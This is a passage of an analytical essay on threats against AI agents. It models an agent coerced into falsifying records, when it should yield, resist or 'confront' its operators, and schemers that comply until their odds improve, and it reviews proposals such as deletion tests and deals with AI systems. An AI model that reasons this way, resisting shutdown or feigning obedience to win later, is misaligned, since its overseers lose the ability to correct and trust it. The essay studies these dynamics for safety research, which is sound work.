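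If the threat is certain, the agent will give up any share of its utility below 100%. Even if the man took 99% in every period, forever, the agent would prefer the remaining 1% to erasure, which gives it 0. Permanent servitude under such a threat is therefore rational for any maximiser of lifetime utility, patient or not, as long as its life in servitude is worth more than 0.

Agreeing to serve forever doesn't bind the agent. It can make the same comparison again next period, and it will keep serving only while the threat remains believable. If the man loses his access to the server, the agent will stop serving him.

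The threatener could instead demand all of the agent's utility for a limited time. Serving for n periods takes away a fraction 1 − γⁿ of the agent's future utility, so a threat with a probability of 50% can extract total service for 6 periods at a discount factor of 0.9, for 68 at 0.99 and for 692 at 0.999. A threatener gains more from patient agents, because they will serve for longer. But if he wants half of an agent's future utility, he has to make it think that he is at least 50% likely to carry out the threat, however patient it is. A long horizon lets him succeed with a barely believable threat only when he wants something that takes a fixed amount of utility from the agent, such as one set of false records.

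### Very small probabilities

With a discount factor of 0.999999, the agent's future is worth a million, and the critical risk for a demand of 5 is five in a million. If the discount factor is exactly 1 and nothing else can end the agent's existence, V is infinite. Yielding and refusing then both have infinite expected utility, so the rule gives no answer. We can still compare the totals up to some date T. Yielding gives T − c and refusing gives (1 − q)T, so yielding is ahead at every date after c/q. For a demand of 5 and a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction, that date is five billion periods away, but the delay makes no difference to an infinitely patient agent, so it would give in to almost any demand from anyone who had any chance of destroying it.

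This resembles the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward so large that paying him raises your expected utility. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan treats this as a security flaw in AI systems that maximise expected utility. An attacker could get such a system to do anything by promising it a large enough reward, which he would never have to deliver.

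A threat of destruction is less open to this kind of abuse than a promised reward, which an attacker can always exaggerate, because destruction can't take more than V from the agent. Other dangers also lower V. If the agent faces a 1% risk of ending in every period, V is only 1/0.01 = 100 even at a discount factor of 1, and the critical risk for a demand of 5 never falls below 5%. As Martin and colleagues found, an agent that has always survived may underestimate these dangers, which would make it easier to threaten.

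The chance of destruction after yielding further limits what a threat can extract. As V grows, the direct loss from meeting the demand matters less, until the agent yields only if q is greater than r. Suppose a stranger with no obvious access to the server threatens the agent, and the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that he can carry out the threat. It also thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the hospital will erase it for falsifying records. The agent should refuse, and the more patient it is, the more it would lose by yielding.

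One proposed remedy for these problems is to bound utility. Razdan explains that this defeats the mugger because no reward he promises can be worth more than the bound. But valuing each additional paperclip as much as the last is not obviously irrational, and adopting a bound only to escape the paradox seems arbitrary. Razdan also reports an objection that a reward might raise the bound, for example by giving the agent a longer life.

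Bounding total lifetime utility makes an agent more vulnerable to threats of destruction. Suppose an agent expects a total of 1,000, but we cap the total that counts at 100. If it gives up 5, it still has 995, far above the cap, so it loses nothing by giving in, whereas it would lose 100 if it were destroyed. It will therefore yield to any threat that has any chance of being real. A smoother bound, under which each additional unit counts for a little less than the one before, has a milder effect of the same kind. The 5 units it gives up are the last ones added to a large total, so they count least. Their share of the total is therefore smaller than 5/1,000, and the critical risk falls below 0.5%.

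We could protect the agent by lowering its discount factor instead, because this reduces V without reducing the utility it would lose by meeting a demand now. But the agent would then give less weight to its future in all its other decisions too. At a discount factor of 0.999, it values 10 units in 200 periods' time at about 8.2 today, so it would give up 5 units now to gain them. At 0.99, it values them at about 1.3 and would not make the trade.

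Another remedy is to treat very small probabilities as 0. According to Razdan, the economist Kenneth Arrow rejected this because any fixed threshold is arbitrary and many unlikely outcomes can together make up all of the probability. In a lottery with a million tickets, an agent that ignored chances below one in 100,000 would ignore every possible winner. The philosopher Nicholas Smith tried to avoid this problem with a threshold that varies between decisions and never exceeds the probability of the most likely outcome. Razdan suggests setting the threshold at least as high as the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed badly. If a stranger's story is less likely than that, any evidence for it is more likely to result from faulty reasoning than from the story being true.

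Razdan thinks this probability might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-made system. That is far too low to help the agent with a million to lose, whose critical risk is 50,000 times as high. A higher threshold of 1% would let an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 ignore a threat with a probability of 0.9%. But the agent would also ignore a fault that had a 0.9% chance of destroying it in every period, and such a fault would reduce V from 1,000 to about 100. A threatener who knew the threshold would also only have to convince the agent that the threat's probability was slightly above 1%.

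### How wealth limits what people pay

Economists similarly ask how much money people would give up to lower their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. This doesn't mean that any one of them would pay $10 million to escape certain death, since most of them don't have that much.

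Money is also part of what makes a life good, so someone who pays to survive has a poorer life left to save. Suppose a person's lifetime utility is the square root of his wealth, w, and death is worth 0. He will pay x to escape a threat with probability q as long as:

√(w − x) ≥ (1 − q)√w

With $100,000, he would pay up to $1,990 to escape a 1% threat, $75,000 to escape a 50% threat, and everything he has to escape a 100% threat. These sums would stay the same if a longer life simply multiplied his utility, because both sides of the inequality would grow in proportion. The same is true of the agent that has to give up a share of every future period.

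The demand for one set of false records is different because the agent loses 5 only once and its later periods are as good as before. Even so, a threatener can get only what the agent is able to give. An agent with a million to lose would accept a loss of up to 10,000 under a 1% threat, but if it can only edit hospital records, the threatener can't get anything else from it. The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests defending against threats by building up resources that are of no use to an extortionist. A doctorate, for example, is safer to own than money because its owner can't hand it over. This is a reason to be wary of giving an AI system access to bank accounts and other computers that it doesn't need.

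### Making the threat believable

So far q has been a given number, but the agent has to estimate it from the threatener's situation. In the basic threat game, a threatener who decides whether to punish only after a refusal will relent if punishing would leave him at all worse off. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) showed that such a threatener can't extract any money. The man with access to the server has a further reason to relent, because erasing the agent would destroy the only thing that could have falsified the records for him.

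*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes four ways a threatener can still make his threat plausible. He can bind himself irrevocably. The man with access to the server might install a script that will erase the agent at midnight unless the records have changed, and then throw away his password. He can also put up a forfeit. If erasing the agent would cost him 3, he could promise to pay a colleague 10 if he backs down, so that backing down would cost him more than carrying out the threat. He can make the agent unsure what would be rational for him to do, perhaps by hinting that he has a better system ready to install. Finally, he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

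None of these has to work perfectly. At a critical risk of 5%, the agent will yield if it thinks there is a 6% chance that the midnight script exists.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who was working on the same problems as Ellsberg in the late 1950s, explained why giving up one's own options can be an advantage in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). An enemy may advance on soldiers who have a bridge behind them, expecting them to run, but if they burn the bridge he has to expect a fight. The Greek general Xenophon put his men with their backs to an impassable ravine for this reason. When both sides want to avoid a disaster, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other with the last clear chance to prevent it. For example, once protesters lying in front of a bulldozer can no longer get out of its way in time, only the driver can save them.

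Once the man has no password, only the agent can stop the midnight script. This makes the threat far more believable, but if the agent misreads the message or can't change the records in time, the man loses the agent and gets nothing. As Schelling noted, a threat can't work on someone who can't hear it, understand it or control himself.

Schelling illustrated the uses of seeming irrational with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks around London with explosives in his pocket and a trigger in his hand. The police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. Schelling doubted that a responsible government could put on such an act whenever it was convenient. But ordinary anger may be enough to make many people's threats credible. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested a model in which anger depends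 on what people believe, and which implies that sending a threat can commit the sender to carrying it out. They ran an experiment in which only some participants could send messages, asked participants about their beliefs, and found results that supported the model. A person who has threatened to erase the agent may therefore be more likely to do so than his material interests suggest.

The stakes also affect whether a threat is worth making. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares what the threatener stands to gain and lose. In the example of Alice's button, she gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if she has to press it. If she has bound herself to press it after a refusal, the threat is profitable on average when the probability that Bob pays is above 1/3. If pressing it cost her $5,000, that probability would have to be above 5/6.

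The essay also suggests that extortion works well only if the threat would harm the target more than the threatener. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) rejects this as a condition for a credible threat, and an example from Schelling supports him. Pedestrians crossing against the lights stop trucks by walking in front of them, though a collision would hurt the pedestrians far more than the drivers. The driver only has to compare the collision with the trouble of braking. Similarly, the records agent compares its own loss from erasure with its own loss from yielding. The man's losses matter to it only as evidence of what he will do.

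### When the target is easy to replace

An operator loses a lot by destroying an agent that nobody can replace. Suppose the records agent's future work is worth 50 to the operator who runs it. Erasing it would lose her 50 if she had no replacement, but only 2 if she could install an equally good system for 2. In the second case, a forfeit of 3 for backing down would be enough to make her carry out the threat, and a little anger could have the same effect.

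Her threat is even stronger if the new system would falsify the records without complaint. Suppose the false records are worth 8 to her. If the agent refuses, she gains 6 by replacing it and nothing by relenting, so she will replace it. If it yields, she gets 8 by keeping it, so she has no reason to erase it afterwards. This is the worst possible position for the agent, because it is certain to lose its future if it refuses and is safe if it yields.

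If the replacement is instead simply better, so that she would gain 3 from the change whatever the agent does about the records, she will erase the agent if it refuses and also after a single act of obedience. Both q and r are then 1, so the agent has no reason to give her anything. Shavell and Spier found the same pattern for threats that would benefit the threatener. If the number of rounds is fixed, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. With no fixed end, the victim can keep the threatener waiting with a stream of payments. The agent could likewise save itself by continuing to provide extra work that makes it worth keeping.

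### Dividing the threat

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) found that a threatener can extract much more if his threat isn't all or nothing. In their model, a strong country demands payments from a weak one under threat of war. If war would hurt both countries, and the strong one can choose only between peace and all-out war, the weak one pays nothing. But if the strong country can take a visible step that leads to war with some probability, it may be able to extract nearly everything.

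Suppose the man threatening the records agent demands half of its utility in every period, and each unit it gives up is worth one unit to him. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total he would receive is worth 50 to him. Erasing the agent would leave him 20 worse off, so if it stops complying and he can do nothing except erase it, he will relent.

Suppose he also has a program that erases the agent with a probability of 10% and otherwise does nothing. If he runs it after a refusal and the agent survives, the agent starts paying again. If he lets the refusal pass, the agent concludes that he will never punish it and stops paying for good. Running the program gives him a 90% chance of getting his payments back and a 10% chance of losing 20. On average, this is worth about 43 to him, so he will run it. He would do the same at any probability of erasure below about 71%.

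The agent can foresee that if it refused in every period, it would face the 10% risk each time, and its future would be worth only about 8.3. It would therefore give up any share of its utility up to about 92% rather than keep refusing. A single threat with a 10% chance of destruction could extract no more than a tenth of its utility. The lottery extracts more because the man can run it again after every refusal.

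If he could run it only once, it would be no more credible than outright erasure, because running it after a refusal would mean he would lose 2 on average and gain nothing. Schwarz and Sonin make the same point about blackmailers in general, who can extract nothing if they can do harm only once or a fixed number of times. Their model also has several stable outcomes, including one in which the weak side never pays, so it shows how much a divisible threat could extract but not that it will extract that much.

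Threateners can also divide the harm itself. Schwarz and Sonin tell the story of Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who had copies of secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything would have made him a hated traitor in both countries, so the king did not take him seriously. De Beaumont then published a pamphlet with a few small extracts and vague hints, and the king gave him what he wanted. A manager who can impose small penalties has the same advantage over one who can only fire people. If firing is the only punishment, a worker only has to put in enough effort to be worth keeping.

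Milder threats are often more believable as well. Schelling pointed out that a tank crew facing a riot may threaten too much, since people doubt that the crew will drive over them. A bumper that automatically gives a mild electric shock can protect the tank better than its guns.

For software, the obvious mild punishment is a temporary suspension. If the agent discounts by calendar time, a guaranteed suspension of six periods lowers its lifetime utility by about 5.9, which is enough to extract a demand of 5. The operator loses only six periods of work, and she can suspend the agent again after the next refusal. A more patient agent is hardly more vulnerable to this threat, because the periods it loses are all near the present. Six periods are also enough at a discount factor of 0.999, and seven are enough at 0.9. If the agent discounts by its own cycles, a suspension doesn't lower its utility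 as long as it is sure to wake up again, so the operator would have to use the lottery.

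## When the agent would resist, and whether offers work better than threats

The records agent may also be able to resist, trying to escape both the demand and the threat. Let σ be the probability that this works. If it does, the agent is safe for good and keeps its whole future utility of 100. If it fails, the man erases the agent at once. Resisting therefore has an expected utility of 100σ.

Suppose the man is certain to carry out his threat, so that refusing is worth 0 and the agent must choose between yielding and resisting. If falsifying the records brings lasting safety, yielding is worth 95, and the agent should resist only when σ is above 95%. But if there is a 1% risk per period that someone shuts it down later, the formula for V gives its future after yielding a value of only about 50, and meeting the demand reduces this to about 45. The agent should then resist when σ is above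 about 45%, so a 50% chance of success would be enough.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

| Risk of shutdown per period after yielding | Value of yielding | Agent resists when σ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 86% |
| 1% | 45 | 45% |
| 10% | 4 | 4% |

The later risk can affect the threshold much more than the size of the demand does. Raising the demand from 5 to 20 would lower each of the first three thresholds by 15 percentage points, while a 1% later risk lowers the threshold by 50.

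To make an agent yield when it could resist, a threatener therefore has to pair his threat with a believable assurance that the agent will be safe if it complies. This is hard because the steps that make the threat believable also show that he is willing and able to erase the agent, and he will still have access to the server next week. Suppose the agent used to put its risk of shutdown at 0.1% per period. Left alone, it had a future worth about 91, so it would have fought only if its chance of winning was at least 91%. If the threat makes it raise its estimate of the risk to 1%, a 45% chance of winning is enough, so the threat may start a fight that would not otherwise have happened.

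Assurance matters most to patient agents:

| Discount factor | Threshold if yielding brings lasting safety | Threshold if a 1% risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 45% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 8.6% |

A very patient agent has almost no reason to fight if yielding makes it safe, because a demand of 5 is tiny next to a future worth 1,000. But if yielding leaves a permanent 1% risk of destruction, the agent loses more than nine-tenths of that value and can recover it only by resisting. So patience makes an agent easier to threaten, as the critical risk showed, but also more dangerous to threaten when yielding would not make it safe.

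The man could give the strongest assurance by arranging to lose his access to the server as soon as the records change. An operator who wants to keep an off switch can't do the same, but she could promise to restore the agent from a backup within ten periods of any shutdown. If the agent counts the restored program as itself, its future under a 1% risk of shutdown is then worth about 91 instead of 50.

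### Waiting for better odds

An agent that yields today can still resist later. Suppose σ is only 20% now but will rise to 90% in twenty periods, and the agent faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each period until then. Resisting now is worth 20, and yielding and never resisting is worth 45. If the agent yields now and resists in twenty periods, it gets about 17 from the periods in between and about 60 from the attempt, after allowing for discounting and the risk of being shut down first. Subtracting the 5 it loses by meeting the demand leaves about 72, which makes this the best of the three plans.

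For twenty periods, this agent behaves exactly like one that has permanently accepted its position. Its obedience is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when it is stronger. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tells a fictional story set in 2028. An AI system that would like power mostly does what its developers ask, because it knows it has no reasonable chance of getting power yet. The developers never learn what it wanted, and a more capable successor takes over.

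An assurance also removes the reason to wait for better odds. Once the agent has given up the 5 and is safe, it gets 100 by carrying on and at most 100 by fighting, however good its odds become. An agent that expects its odds to stay the same also has no reason to wait, so it should fight at once or not at all.

### A model in which resistance always succeeds

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studied this choice for an artificial general intelligence, a system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. The agent gets the same reward in every period until humans shut it down, which they do with probability p per period. It can instead "confront" them, which always succeeds. Doing so makes the agent lose a one-off amount C of reward and miss one period's reward, but after that nobody can shut it down.

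With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperating forever is worth 50.25 and confronting at once is worth 99 − C, where C is the penalty for confronting. The agent therefore confronts if C is below 48.75. For less patient agents, the limit is much lower. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 3.7 even if the risk is 10% per period. At 0.5, the agent would not confront even if C were zero and the risk were 50%, because it would lose more from the missed reward than it would gain from safety.

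These sums are right, but much of the conclusion comes from assuming that the agent always wins. In one of Saklakov's examples, C is 1 and confronting is better than cooperating by almost 48. If the agent instead has a 50% chance of success and is destroyed if it fails, confronting is worth 0.5 × 99 − 1 = 48.5. Cooperating is worth 50.25, so the agent prefers to cooperate. Saklakov also assumes that the odds and the cost stay constant, and admits in a footnote that the analysis would be more complicated for an agent that was becoming more capable.

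A second theorem includes the humans' choice to trust the agent or shut it down first. A peace in which they trust it and it cooperates can be stable if the agent would lose something by confronting them. If it would lose nothing, the humans can foresee this, and there is no stable peace. Saklakov concludes that people should mainly try to give such systems values that make confrontation unattractive.

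Humans can also remove the agent's reason to confront them by lowering p, the risk of shutdown per period. If C is 10, that reason disappears once p falls below about 0.12%. If p is 0, the agent has no reason to confront them even if C is 0. At C = 50 and p = 1%, the agent slightly prefers to cooperate. But if suspicious humans raise p to 2%, cooperating is worth only about 34 while confronting is still worth 49, so their precaution gives the agent a reason to confront them.

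The paper also states that almost any misaligned system, meaning one whose goals don't count harm to humans as a loss, would have a reason to confront. It relies on the theorem of Turner and colleagues about power-seeking, which does not show this. In the example with three permanent states, a third of the ways of assigning the rewards favoured shutdown. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the benefit of avoiding shutdown outweighs the losses from doing so, and by Saklakov's formula it sometimes doesn't.

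### When winning brings more than safety

In the calculations for the records agent, winning gives it only what it would have had without the threat. But an agent that defeated its operators might also get control of their computers and money. If these raised its utility from 1 to 10 per period, winning would be worth 1,000. It would then fight at any chance of winning above 9.5%, even if yielding were perfectly safe, so assuring it of safety would no longer be enough to make it yield. If the extra resources raised its utility only to 1.1 per period, winning would be worth 110 and the threshold would be 86%.

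*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, suggests training AI systems to be of the second kind. They would still want more resources, but each additional dollar would matter less to them than the one before. Such a system would rather have $40 for certain than a 50% chance of $100. The essay recommends aiming for this utility function, where w is the system's wealth in dollars:

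u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α determines how risk-averse the system is. With α = 0.01, having $394 gives a utility of about 0.98, and owning the universe gives 1. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and gets nothing if it tries and fails. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it what they promised. A promise of about $394 is enough to make cooperating as good as rebelling, because 0.51 × 0.98 is about 0.5. Paid as a wage to a system that discounts by 10% per year, this comes to about 10 cents per day. A system that valued every dollar equally would need to be promised about 98% of the universe under the same odds.

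The proposal doesn't need a precise level of risk aversion. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the required payment would be 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million or $1,000 per day, and *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a day's work by a very capable system would be worth much more than that. Too much risk aversion would be a problem, though, because the system would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

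All of this depends on the system thinking it is more likely to get paid than to win. If it gives itself a 99% chance of winning and thinks humans are 98% likely to pay, no sum is large enough, since no payment can give it a utility above 1. The essay acknowledges that extremely powerful systems might be in this position, and the hope is that people can pay earlier ones to help make the later ones safe. Its explanation of why the training would work is only a conjecture. A well-informed, rational system that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not be risk-averse about money, so training it to be risk-averse should change what it wants.

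Risk aversion would also make a system easier to threaten. With α = 0.01 and $1,000 in the bank, it would pay up to about $540 to escape a 1% chance of losing everything, while a system that valued every dollar equally would pay up to $10. As with the agents with bounded utility, the last units it gives up are worth little to it. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers the danger that outsiders might outbid the developers for a system's services, and replies that the system would probably trust the developers' promises more. This reply is weaker against threats, because a threat can work even if the system thinks the outsider is unlikely to carry it out.

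### Rewards and punishments

We can use the same comparison to ask how people should influence an agent that might resist. Take the agent that faces a 1% risk of shutdown after yielding and would fight if σ were above 45%. An operator could offer it something worth 20 if it stays peaceful. Cooperation is then worth about 65, so the agent would fight only if σ were above about 65%. Or she could make failed resistance end in something 50 worse than destruction, perhaps by keeping the agent running in a condition where it would rather not exist. Resisting is then worth 100σ − 50(1 − σ), which is more than 45 only if σ is above about 64%.

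With these numbers, a reward of 20 and a punishment of 50 work about equally well. But the agent suffers the punishment only if it loses, so a punishment works less well on a stronger agent, which the operator has more reason to fear. To restrain an agent whose chance of winning, σ, is 95%, the operator would have to offer it about 50 or threaten it with something about 995 worse than destruction. In general, a punishment has to be 1/(1 − σ) times as large as a reward to have the same effect.

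Punishments appeal to an operator because she never has to carry out a threat that works, whereas she has to deliver a reward each time the agent cooperates. Human societies also rely on punishments, and Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that they could restrain even a system with no concern for human welfare. His example is a superintelligent paperclip maker that needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, the humans can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as a fine or a limit on the system's electricity.

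Stealing the zinc is the system's best option if nobody responds, but it is worse than buying if the humans impose the sanction. They will impose it if they would lose more by letting the theft go. The system can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. This threat is easier to believe than the threat to erase the records agent, because the humans get their zinc back by carrying it out, which gives them a reason to act even without anger or a script.

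Thompson's basic model assumes that humans always catch the system stealing and are strong enough to punish it. Suppose instead that they sometimes fail, and that the system values unpunished stealing at 10, buying at 6, and punished stealing at −4. The system then does better by stealing unless humans punish it at least 29% of the time. The paper argues that a system too powerful for humans to punish might still hold back, because humans could flee to a rival system or would produce less in future if it took everything. It concedes that humans do badly if they can't punish or escape the system and the system doesn't care about the future.

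### Objections to threatening AI systems

In an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objects to deterring AI systems with threats. He is concerned with harm that people inflict mainly because the system doesn't want it, in order to influence what it does. He does not count everything a system dislikes as a threat. For example, developers may retrain a system after it misbehaves in order to improve it, whatever it wants.

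His moral objection begins with the possibility that AI systems are moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Developers would then be creating beings to serve human purposes and punishing them for not cooperating, often without giving them a fair way to leave. He thinks any punishment should at least meet the standards people apply to each other, so it should be limited, humane and proportionate, even if something crueller would deter better. He suspects those standards are themselves too low, given the history of criminal justice.

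Carlsmith also has a prudential objection. When a threat fails and the threatener carries it out, they use their power to make someone else worse off even though this no longer serves any other purpose. He thinks that very powerful agents doing this to each other is roughly the worst way the future could go. He would like human civilisation not to be the first to bring threats into its relations with AI systems, partly because those systems may one day be powerful enough to make threats of their own. He admits that the game theory is complicated and that never threatening anyone might leave people open to exploitation.

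These objections are much stronger against a punishment 50 worse than destruction than against Thompson's sanctions. A fine for theft can be proportionate, and taking back the zinc still serves a purpose after the threat has failed. But a fine big enough to deter a very strong agent might not be proportionate, for the same reason that the punishment in our example grew from 50 to 995.

### Testing a system by threatening to delete it

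Some people would threaten AI systems to learn about them. *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, by Guive, discusses an experiment to find out whether a model is a schemer, meaning one that manipulates its own training so that it can later gain power for goals its developers didn't intend. The experimenters train a model and tell it that they will soon delete its weights. They will carry out the deletion unless the model escapes, or admits to being a schemer and lets them study it in exchange for a later reward.

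We learn little from an ordinary test, because a schemer can behave well and wait. In our example, waiting was worth 72 to the agent, so it would want a reward worth more than 72 for admitting its plans, or more than 144 if it thought it had only a 50% chance of getting the reward. If the agent is certain that it will be deleted unless it resists or takes a deal, waiting is worth nothing, and its best alternative to a deal is to resist now, which is worth 20. A reward worth slightly more than 40 is then enough, even if the agent thinks it has only a 50% chance of getting it.

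The test works only if the model believes the threat. Guive suggests that the experimenters could sign a contract to pay a third party a ruinous sum, say $10 billion, if they fail to delete a model that accepts deletion. This is Ellsberg's idea of putting up a forfeit. A schemer might also accept deletion to make people trust similar models, which could then pursue the same goals, or because it hopes that future AI systems will reward it. Neither reason would apply to a maximiser of lifetime utility, unless it expected someone to recreate it and counted the new version as itself. The test should therefore work unusually well on such an agent, while a schemer with world-directed utility might pass it.

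A model might also try to escape because it is imitating a villain from science fiction. Guive thinks there is a 10% chance that the next big advance in language models will produce schemers. He estimates that a schemer would try to escape 55% of the time and any other model 5% of the time. If a model did try, the probability that it was a schemer would rise from 10% to 55%. But if non-schemers tried 20% of the time, it would rise only to about 23%. He therefore suggests tracing which training texts most influenced the attempt, so that experimenters can discount an attempt that comes from stories about evil computers.

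The test would be expensive, since it destroys a trained model, though companies could share one experiment. Guive takes seriously the possibility that it would be immoral, but replies that developers already alter and delete models whenever they like, and that releasing a dangerous one would be wrong too. This doesn't fully answer Carlsmith, who also has doubts about how AI systems are ordinarily treated. The test also gives the model no assurance, because it deletes the models that accept deletion quietly. If later systems learn about this, they may conclude that good behaviour won't keep them safe.

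### Making deals that an AI system can believe

Carlsmith prefers to make cooperation more attractive, and Redwood Research describes a possible deal. A company would offer compensation to a system that may be hiding its goals. In return, the system would show how it is misaligned and stop undermining safety research. The company would give the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, and the system could spend it on anything harmless. The foundation would usually hold most of it until people can check whether the system did what it agreed to do.

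Redwood Research thinks such an offer could appeal to early systems, because they would have less than a 1% chance of gaining much control over the future by themselves, and newer models that may not share their goals will soon replace them. The argument is particularly strong for a maximiser of lifetime utility, since it gains nothing from a successor's success. But it also gains nothing from a donation spent after its own end, so the company would have to offer it further existence, or something it can enjoy while it exists. Carlsmith mentions storing copies of AI systems and rewarding them later, once people understand them better. If the agent discounts by calendar time at 0.99 per period, a reward that arrives 100 periods late has to be about 2.7 times as large to be worth as much. As with a pause, the delay makes no difference to an agent that discounts by its own cycles, as long as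 it counts the restored copy as itself.

The agent also has to believe the promise. If the records agent thinks there is a 50% chance of getting the reward of 20, the reward raises its threshold only from 45% to 55%. Redwood Research compares this problem to a cause of war identified by the political scientist James Fearon, in which rational states can end up fighting because neither can bind itself to keep an agreement. AI systems can't enforce contracts in court, and people control nearly everything the systems see. A system that admits to scheming has to give up its secret first and hope that people reward it afterwards.

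Carlsmith separates making sure that the reward will arrive from giving the system enough evidence that it will. He is fairly optimistic about the second, because very capable systems should be good at finding out the truth, which helps anyone whose offer is genuine. But researchers have already made false offers to AI systems in experiments, which gives a system good reason to doubt real ones. He suggests setting up a communication channel that nobody ever uses to lie to the system. In an easier version of the deletion test, by contrast, the experimenters would only pretend that they were going to delete the model, and would alter its internal workings to make it more credulous.

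A record of keeping small promises would help too. Redwood Research recommends paying at once when a system can show immediately that a deal has improved its behaviour. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that a system can easily believe a promise to pay a few cents, because the developers would save almost nothing by breaking it.

Some benefits can go to every AI system, whether or not it cooperates. Carlsmith gives the example of legal protections. These make cooperation more attractive but do little for a system that takes over, since a successful takeover would probably end the legal order. If a law reduced the records agent's risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, yielding would be worth 86 instead of 45, and nobody would have to pay the agent anything. But the operator could then no longer switch it off whenever she was worried about it, and many people would be reluctant to give up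 that power over a system they didn't understand.

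## Repeated demands and a reputation for refusing

A man who gets one set of false records by threatening the agent has learned that his threat works. He may come back next week and may also tell other people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that an agent that gives in can therefore lose much more than the sum demanded.

### What yielding costs over a lifetime

Suppose that an agent which yields meets the same demand again with probability ρ in each later period, and yields each time. If it refuses and survives, everyone leaves it alone. A demand that may arrive t periods from now costs the agent ργᵗc on average, so the whole stream, including the first payment, costs:

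c + ργc + ργ²c + … = c(1 + ργ/(1 − γ))

Refusing still loses the agent qV on average, as it did when the man made his demand only once. The agent therefore yields when:

c(1 + ργ/(1 − γ)) ≤ qV

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bracket is 1 + 99ρ. The table shows the largest demand that the agent should meet.

| Chance of the demand in each later period (ρ) | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
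| 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 25.1 | 50.3 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

These limits fall quickly because giving in protects the agent only until the next demand. If ρ is 10%, the utility that the agent can expect before then is about 9.2, and it should give up at most q times that amount. With repeated demands of 5, it ends up losing 54.5, so the critical risk rises from 5% to 54.5%.

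Repetition also removes most of the extra vulnerability of patient agents. At an execution probability of 50%, a single threat can extract up to 5 from an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 500 from one with a discount factor of 0.999. With repeated demands and a ρ of 10%, these limits fall to 2.6 and 5.0. The patient agent has far more to lose from destruction, but it also gives far more weight to later demands.

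An agent that gives in now, hoping to refuse next time, will face the same choice with the same numbers if nothing has changed by then. Refusing can't be better then unless it is also better now.

The weakest assumption here is that an agent who refuses will be left alone. Political Science Now describes research by Gilbert on the FARC and the ELN, two Colombian armed groups that lived partly off extortion. She argues that they used kidnapping much as a tax office uses fines, to recover missed payments and discourage others from missing theirs, so refusing such a group attracts its attention.

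Suppose the agent faces new threats just as often after refusing as after yielding, with ρ at 10% and q at 50%. If it refuses every time, its future is worth about 8.4, compared with 45.5 if it gives in to every demand of 5. If one refusal ended the threats for good, refusing would be worth 50, and the agent should refuse.

### A reputation needs a survivor

Suppose the man threatens the agent with a penalty that would lower its utility by 20, and he is certain to impose it if the agent refuses. If ρ is 10%, the agent should refuse and accept the penalty, because refusing leaves it with 80 and a reputation that deters other people, while yielding leaves it with 45.5.

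If the threatener is instead certain to erase the agent for refusing, refusing leaves the agent with 0. A reputation for refusing would have spared it later demands worth 49.5, but it has to exist to benefit. If the threat has a 50% chance of being carried out, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving to benefit, so the reputation is worth about 25 to it.

When refusal means certain destruction, the agent refuses only if yielding to every demand would make its future worth less than zero. For a demand of 5, this happens when ρ is above about 19%. At 20%, the demands would take a total of 104 from a future worth 100, leaving −4. The agent then prefers destruction, whether or not anyone learns that it refused.

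A refusal might benefit other agents even if it doesn't benefit the one that refuses. Suppose thirty copies of the records agent work in other hospitals, and each will face a demand of 5 if this one gives in. If the man is certain to erase this copy after a refusal, refusing loses its future output of 100 but saves 5 here and 150 elsewhere. A system with world-directed utility that counts all accurate records should refuse. So should a system that regards the copies' periods as part of its own lifetime and adds up their utility. But a maximiser of lifetime utility that counts only its own run gets 95 from yielding and 0 from refusing. Its sum leaves out the copies' gains, so it yields, although it would benefit if another copy refused first.

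The other copies may not gain either. Erasing one copy shows that the software sometimes refuses, but also that the man carries out his threats. If the others had thought there was a 4% chance that he would do so, they would have refused a single demand of 5. After seeing him erase one of them, they may well pay. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, says that kidnappers who hold many captives may kill some of them to make the families and employers of the rest pay quickly.

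### The chain-store paradox

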